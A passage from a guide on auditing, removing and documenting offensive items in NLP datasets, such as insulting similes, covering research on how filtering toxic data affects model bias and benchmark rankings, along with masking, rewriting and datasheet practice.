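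The writers may have produced more insults about disability than about other subjects, so the ratio doesn't show that the readers made mistakes. Someone should reread the 40 removed items, preferably someone who didn't remove them, which takes about 20 minutes. If 34 of them break the rule, the builder can restore the other six and accept a ratio of about 5.6. If only ten break it, the readers have probably been treating any mention of disability as an insult and removing sentences like "Her wheelchair took the corner like a racing car."

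A ratio near 1 can also hide mistakes. If the readers had removed only six of the 200 items, the rate would be 3%, about the same as for everything else. But those six could all be harmless while 34 insults remain in the dataset. Someone has to reread some of the kept items about each group to notice this.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If five items mention a religion and the readers removed one, the ratio is again 6.5, but the approximate range is 1 to 38. A builder should reread every removed item about such a group. Comparing many groups will also produce some high ratios by chance. Stranisci and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but in a small dataset it's easier to reread the items.

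The builder can count the mentions by searching the unfiltered dataset for identity terms and related words, such as "wheelchair" and "deaf". In a dataset of similes, the search should cover both halves of each comparison. The list of terms will miss some mentions, but a rough count is enough to find a large imbalance.

Subjects that aren't protected groups, such as politics, illness, weight and sex, are also worth checking. A reader who dislikes jokes about politicians may remove most of them without noticing, leaving the dataset with hardly any political language. The audit's readers gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences, more than any other reason except practical information.

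This check is possible only if the dataset's builders saved the removed items. Nobody outside the Fig-QA team can do it for that dataset, because the published files contain only the sentences the team kept. The team was reasonable to take particular care over protected groups, but reviewers who look hardest at sentences about certain groups are also likely to remove more of the harmless sentences about those groups.

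### Effects on models trained on the data

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model less biased. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small language models on about 100 million words of text, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Classifiers had labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. Training without those sentences significantly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes and slightly lowered its scores on tests of grammar and basic knowledge.

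They then trained another model after removing the same number of harmless sentences instead. Performance fell by a similar amount, but bias fell less, so removing the toxic text seems to have caused the extra reduction in bias. In a third version, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases. The organisers of the BabyLM competition, which supplied the text, have since released a detoxified version (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

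However, a model trained on fewer insults may be worse at recognising them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as this share grew.

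The extra toxic text also made the models ruder, as one would expect, but easier to correct. Li and colleagues scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100, using prompts from a test called ToxiGen:

| Treatment after training | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on people's preferences between answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
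| Strong adjustment of the model's internal activity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a clearer internal representation of it, which later treatment can then suppress. The strong adjustment harmed general text prediction more in the model trained with 4chan data than in the clean one. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, the adjusted models' output became more toxic again. Perspective API, which scored the output, misses many subtle insults, so the real differences may be smaller or larger.

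These results are compatible with the BabyLM experiment. Both teams found that a model trained on more toxic text behaves worse without treatment afterwards. Trhlik and colleagues didn't treat their BabyLM models after training, and Li and colleagues found the advantage of toxic text only after such treatment. A builder therefore has a good reason to remove insults if the data will train a model that people use directly, while someone training a model to detect abuse has a good reason to keep them.

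Other researchers doubt that filtering alone can prevent toxic output. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text about biological threats from training data durably limited what a model knew about them, but its results for models trained on data filtered for general harmfulness were much less encouraging. It discusses the possibility that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

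Models may be able to learn to understand offensive text without learning to imitate it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) measured how toxic a model's output was and how well its internal activity distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones. The researchers found a trade-off between reducing toxic output and recognizing toxic comments, but a special training method balanced these goals better than the alternatives they tried. If such methods become common, developers will have less reason to delete offensive training data.

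All of these experiments changed a large part of a model's training, whereas someone filtering a small simile dataset like Fig-QA might remove a few hundred sentences. Removing them would probably have little effect on a model already trained on billions of words, unless its task is to write or explain similes.

### Effects on tests

A test without insults can't measure how well a model understands insults, and the test's name usually won't show that they are missing. People may take a high score on a figurative language test as evidence that a model understands all figurative language, including the hostile kind. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* mentions GPT-4o's trouble with hateful metaphors, a problem that a cleaned test would have hidden.

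Removing insults can also change which model comes out ahead. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary items and 100 insults, and two models get the following scores:

| | Ordinary items | Insults | Full test | Cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Model B | 93% | 90% | 92.7% | 93% |

With these invented numbers, Model B is better on the full test and Model A is better on the cleaned one. Removing items won't always change the order. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) mentions a test of drug interactions whose rules excluded some items. When researchers used the excluded items, every model did worse at separating true interactions from false ones, but the order of the two trained models stayed the same.

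A builder who has kept the removed items can check whether the removals change how models rank by running a few models on the test before and after cleaning. If the ranking changes, the test's description should warn users that its scores don't cover insults. If generic insults stay in the test, the builder can also report a separate score for them, so that users can easily spot a model that does well overall but badly on insults.

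## Deleting, masking, replacing or keeping an item, and documenting the choice

When readers agree that an item breaks the removal rule, the builder has to decide what to do with it. Besides deleting it, the builder has at least six other options, and can use different ones for different items.

| Option | What it protects | What it distorts | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the item | Anyone who would have read it or used a model trained on it | The range of language in the dataset | Slurs and group derogation that the dataset doesn't need |
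| Mask a name or term | The person or group behind the masked word, if nothing else gives them away | The type of insult, and sometimes the meaning | Names of private people in scraped text |
| Rewrite it | The target of the original wording | The record of what people wrote | Training data in which the exact wording matters little |
| Replace it with an equivalent | The same people as deletion | Little, if the new item tests the same skill | Small commissioned test sets |
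| Keep it with a label | Users who choose to filter it out | Nothing in the text | Generic insults |
| Move it to a separate file | People who open only the main file | The main file, as much as deletion does | Items that are useful for studying abuse or checking the filtering |
| Restrict access | The public, as long as recipients don't pass the data on | Who can check or repeat the research | Datasets in which many items are offensive |

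### Masking a name or a term

Masking replaces a word with a placeholder, as GoEmotions did with names and religions. Masking the name in "Councillor Dunn has a face like a dropped pie" gives "PERSON has a face like a dropped pie", which is a generic insult. This protects Dunn, but the builder also has to change the label, or a model trained to recognise targeted insults will learn from an example that no longer has a target. Masking also fails if the rest of the text identifies the person, as "the councillor who flooded the library" would to anyone in the town.

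Masking the name of a group is less effective, because "GROUP drive like parked cars" still demeans somebody and the context may reveal whom. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2022) labelled 40,429 Korean comments on news articles and YouTube videos for *KOLD*. In 55.1% of the offensive comments with an identified target group, annotators marked no words as the target, and the title of the article or video often identified the group. Masking words in those comments would therefore do very little to hide the target.

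Masking a figurative item can also destroy what it was supposed to test. "He has the memory of a dementia patient" has no particular meaning once a placeholder covers the last two words.

Masking is more useful in a paper about the data than in the data itself. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text*, an early version of the paper by Kirk and colleagues, suggest replacing identity terms and slurs with placeholders, so that readers can see how a hateful sentence works without seeing an attack on a particular group. They are more doubtful about masking harmful words in the data researchers work with, because this would probably constrain the research.

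### Rewriting and replacing

A builder could rewrite "Old people drive like parked cars" as "My uncle drives like a parked car", which keeps the joke about slow driving but removes the generalisation about old people. However, nobody wrote the new sentence for the original task, and the literal interpretation supplied with the old one no longer fits. The problem is worse with scraped text, because the dataset would attribute words to a forum user who never said them. Rewriting also introduces the rewriter's habits, as may have happened with the language model in the BabyLM experiment. A builder who rewrites items should mark them and keep the originals outside the release.

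Replacing an item means asking a writer for a new one, which is cheap for commissioned data. Fig-QA's writers earned $0.33 a pair, so 100 new pairs at that rate would cost $33 plus the platform's fees. The replacement should match the original in difficulty as well as subject, because replacing sarcastic similes with straightforward ones makes a test easier. Someone also has to check the new items against the same rule.

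### Two datasets that kept offensive items

Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, tested whether eight models could detect and explain figurative meaning in memes. One of their three sources was FigMemes, a collection of political memes from a 4chan board known for hateful material. They randomly sampled 30 of its memes and considered 17 potentially offensive, including to religious and social groups. Because the sample was small, the true share of such memes in FigMemes could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

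Zhou and colleagues kept the offensive memes. They explain that their study is about understanding figurative language and doesn't promote the content, and that access to the dataset is controlled. Keeping the memes seems reasonable, because deleting around half of them would have left a very different test, whose results nobody could compare with earlier ones. They also cite several studies that link offensive memes with sarcasm, so deletion would probably have removed much of the sarcasm they wanted to test.

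But their account of the decision lacks detail. They don't state the rule they used to judge the 30 memes or mark which of the others are offensive. At ten seconds each, one person could have read all 1,300-plus FigMemes items in the study in about four hours. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe FigMemes as publicly available, so it's hard to tell how much protection the access controls provide.

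Jeong and colleagues kept offensive material for a different reason, since they built KOLD to train programs that detect it. They replaced usernames, web addresses and email addresses with placeholders, but kept the names of politicians and entertainers. They argue that offensive language is difficult to detect without those names.

The closest experiment in their paper compared a model given only the comments with one also given the titles. The two were almost equally good at detecting offence, with F1 scores of 76.9 and 77.2, but at identifying the target group the comment-only model scored 42.8, compared with 55.9. Removing names may also make targets harder to identify, and 3,899 of the comments in KOLD target an individual. Still, a placeholder like PERSON would show that the target was an individual, so the argument for keeping real names is strongest where understanding a comment depends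 on knowing something about the person, as with a mocking nickname.

Anyone can download KOLD, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prevent all malicious use. There is much less reason to accept this risk with a dataset of commissioned similes, which can be used to test figurative language without including real people's names.

### How much restricted access protects

Terms of use are hard to enforce. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a review of 14 image datasets, companies obtained *MegaFace*, a collection of face photographs, even though 69% of its pictures had licences that prohibited commercial use. The review recommends that builders of sensitive datasets consider each request for access individually and reject those that don't match the dataset's purpose.

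This takes work for as long as the dataset is in use, and it can shut out people without a university address. It would be excessive for a dataset with a few hundred generic insults. It better suits a separate file of removed items, which few people need and which is almost entirely offensive text.

### What to record

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions, as electronic components come with datasheets. One question is whether people who look at the data might find any of it "offensive, insulting, threatening" or otherwise upsetting. A dataset builder who answers "yes" should explain why.

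This question covers only what is still in the dataset. A builder who had deleted 500 insults and missed none could truthfully answer "no". Builders are also asked to describe any cleaning, including the removal of items, and to say whether they saved the raw data. They are not specifically asked for the removal rule or the number of items removed for each reason.

HARMCHECK, a checklist by Kirk and colleagues that builders can add to a datasheet, doesn't fill this gap either. It is for researchers who deliberately study harmful text, and concentrates on protecting people during the work and presenting examples carefully. A builder who removes insults should therefore add a separate statement with the following information:

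- the written rule, its worked examples and the list of protected traits
- who read which items, with any relevant background the readers agree to disclose
- how many items broke each clause of the rule, and whether the builder deleted, masked, rewrote or moved them
- how often the readers agreed, for each part of the dataset
- an estimate of how many rule-breaking items the readers missed
- which kinds of insult the builder knowingly kept, and how many there are

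A dataset's documentation should give separate agreement figures for its parts, because an overall description can hide a weak one. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries and has otherwise exemplary documentation. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.13 in its Kenyan part. A dataset with training and test portions should report agreement separately for at least those two.

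All of this belongs in one place, unlike the two differing statements in the Fig-QA paper.

### How often builders answer such questions

No available study counts how many dataset builders answer the question about offensive content in *Datasheets for Datasets*, but studies of related questions suggest that many would leave it blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 71.5% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no card. Of the 321 cards it examined, only 9% had any content under the heading for social impact, biases and limitations, and 12% described the annotators. Fig-QA's card, which appeared in June 2022 and warned about insults, was better than most.

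Popular datasets have fuller documentation, but not necessarily about harm. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards from March 2023. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

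More recently, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 Responsible NLP checklists that authors had completed and EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology, had published. In the main track, the question about identifying or offensive content had the lowest rate of "yes" answers and the highest rate of "not applicable" among the six questions about datasets and other research materials.

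"Not applicable" may often be right, since many papers use only well-known public data. Authors who only deleted usernames could reasonably answer "yes", because the question covers personal information as well as offensive content. When main-track authors answered "no" to any question that required an explanation, about 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing, though Jinnath and Zhao concede that a short explanation can be adequate.

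In 2026, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, began requiring dataset submissions to include responsible-AI information in a machine-readable format called Croissant. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 102 papers, mostly about popular datasets, for this information and found that 94% described cleaning or preprocessing, 67% analysed annotation quality, 43% described the annotators, and 30% discussed sensitive information. None of the format's 30 fields is specifically for offensive content, so a builder could fill in all of them without mentioning removed insults. The preprocessing field is probably the best place to link to the removal statement.

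Arda and colleagues also built a system that drafts these fields from a paper. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make builders think about their choices. Automation faces a more basic obstacle with removals, because no system can extract a count that nobody wrote down. Readers can record a clause number in a second or two when they flag an item, but to reconstruct their reasons a year later, they would have to read everything again.

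Even a complete statement doesn't guarantee good filtering. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out that conference policies still mostly call for descriptions of a dataset. Users can learn from a description that only one tired person read 13,000 sentences, but they still have to decide whether that review was good enough.

### A model statement

The following statement is for an imaginary dataset of single metaphors and similes, so there are no pairs to keep together. All the numbers are invented.

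> Paid writers produced 10,000 metaphors and similes, and version 1.0 contains 9,815 of them. Two readers, A and B, independently checked every item against the attached rule, which protects age, disability or illness, ethnicity or nationality, religion, sex and sexual orientation, but not appearance. Both readers flagged 115 items, A alone flagged 75, B alone flagged 85, and neither flagged 9,725 (kappa 0.58). The attached table gives these counts separately for the training and test portions. The readers then discussed every flagged item, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements. The builders kept 90 of the 275 flagged items and removed the other 185: 148 demeaned a group (41 for age, 38 for sex, 35 for disability or illness, 19 for ethnicity or nationality, and 15 for religion), 22 insulted an identifiable person, and 15 contained a slur. They deleted the 22 insults to identifiable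 people, and researchers can request the other 163 removed items. Nobody masked or rewrote any item. The builders knowingly kept 640 insults that target no identifiable person and attack no protected trait (210 about looks, 130 about intelligence, and 300 about behaviour or character), and labelled them "generic" so users can leave them out. Of the 185 removed items, A had flagged 150 and B had flagged 140, including 105 that both had flagged. This suggests that they missed about 15 others, or more if they have the same blind spots. A third person reread 300 randomly chosen items from the final version and found none that broke the rule. Anyone can report an item or question a removal by writing to the address on the dataset's page and giving the item's number if it has one. The builders will withdraw an item that may insult a real person within two working days, while they consider the report.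 They will answer all other reports within 30 days and list every change in a public log.

The estimate of 15 missed items comes from the capture–recapture formula, since (150 × 140) / 105 = 200, and the readers found 185.

The separate figures for group derogation and generic insults let users see that the builders kept "He has a face like a dropped pie" deliberately, and that "Old people drive like parked cars" is a mistake they can report. Someone who follows the French list of protected traits, which includes physical appearance, can drop the 210 insults about looks without rereading the dataset.

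### Complaints and corrections after release

Some complaints will be about items that break the rule, which the builder can remove in the next version. The dataset may also contain other items of the same kind. If someone reports the simile about a retirement home, the builder should also search for mentions of care homes, bingo halls and walking sticks.

A complaint about a generic insult is different, because the builder followed the rule in keeping it. The builder can explain why they kept the insult, or decide that the rule was wrong, change it, and reread the items it affects. People should also be able to question removals. A disabled researcher, for example, might ask to see the removed items about disability and find several that were harmless.

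Gebru and colleagues' questions about maintenance are a good basis for this process. They cover how to contact the person responsible, whether there is a list of errors, how users will hear about updates, and whether old versions will stay available. About half of the 102 papers that Arda and colleagues checked described a plan for maintenance or new versions.

Researchers need old versions of a dataset to reproduce earlier results, but leaving those versions online continues to distribute the item that someone complained about. A sensible compromise is to provide old versions on request and to identify withdrawn items in the public log by number, without repeating their text. An insult to a real person should be removed from the old versions as well.

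Researchers should also give the version number with every score. Removing a few items usually makes little difference, since taking 5 items out of a test of 1,000 can change a model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A rule change that removed 100 items could matter much more.

Corrections can take a long time. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* describes an online art project that let people upload photographs of themselves and see how a model trained on ImageNet, a large image collection from 2009, labeled them. Some of the labels were insults. A week after the project launched, the ImageNet team took down the collection's "Person" category. A later analysis by a group that included ImageNet team members found that 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people were potentially offensive.

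A correction also doesn't reach every copy of a dataset. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, another collection of face photographs, withdrew it, but the same review found that people were still downloading it from a file-sharing site and that other researchers had published datasets derived from it. A builder can email everyone who requested access and ask the owners of derived datasets to make the same change. Models already trained on a withdrawn item won't change unless their developers retrain them.
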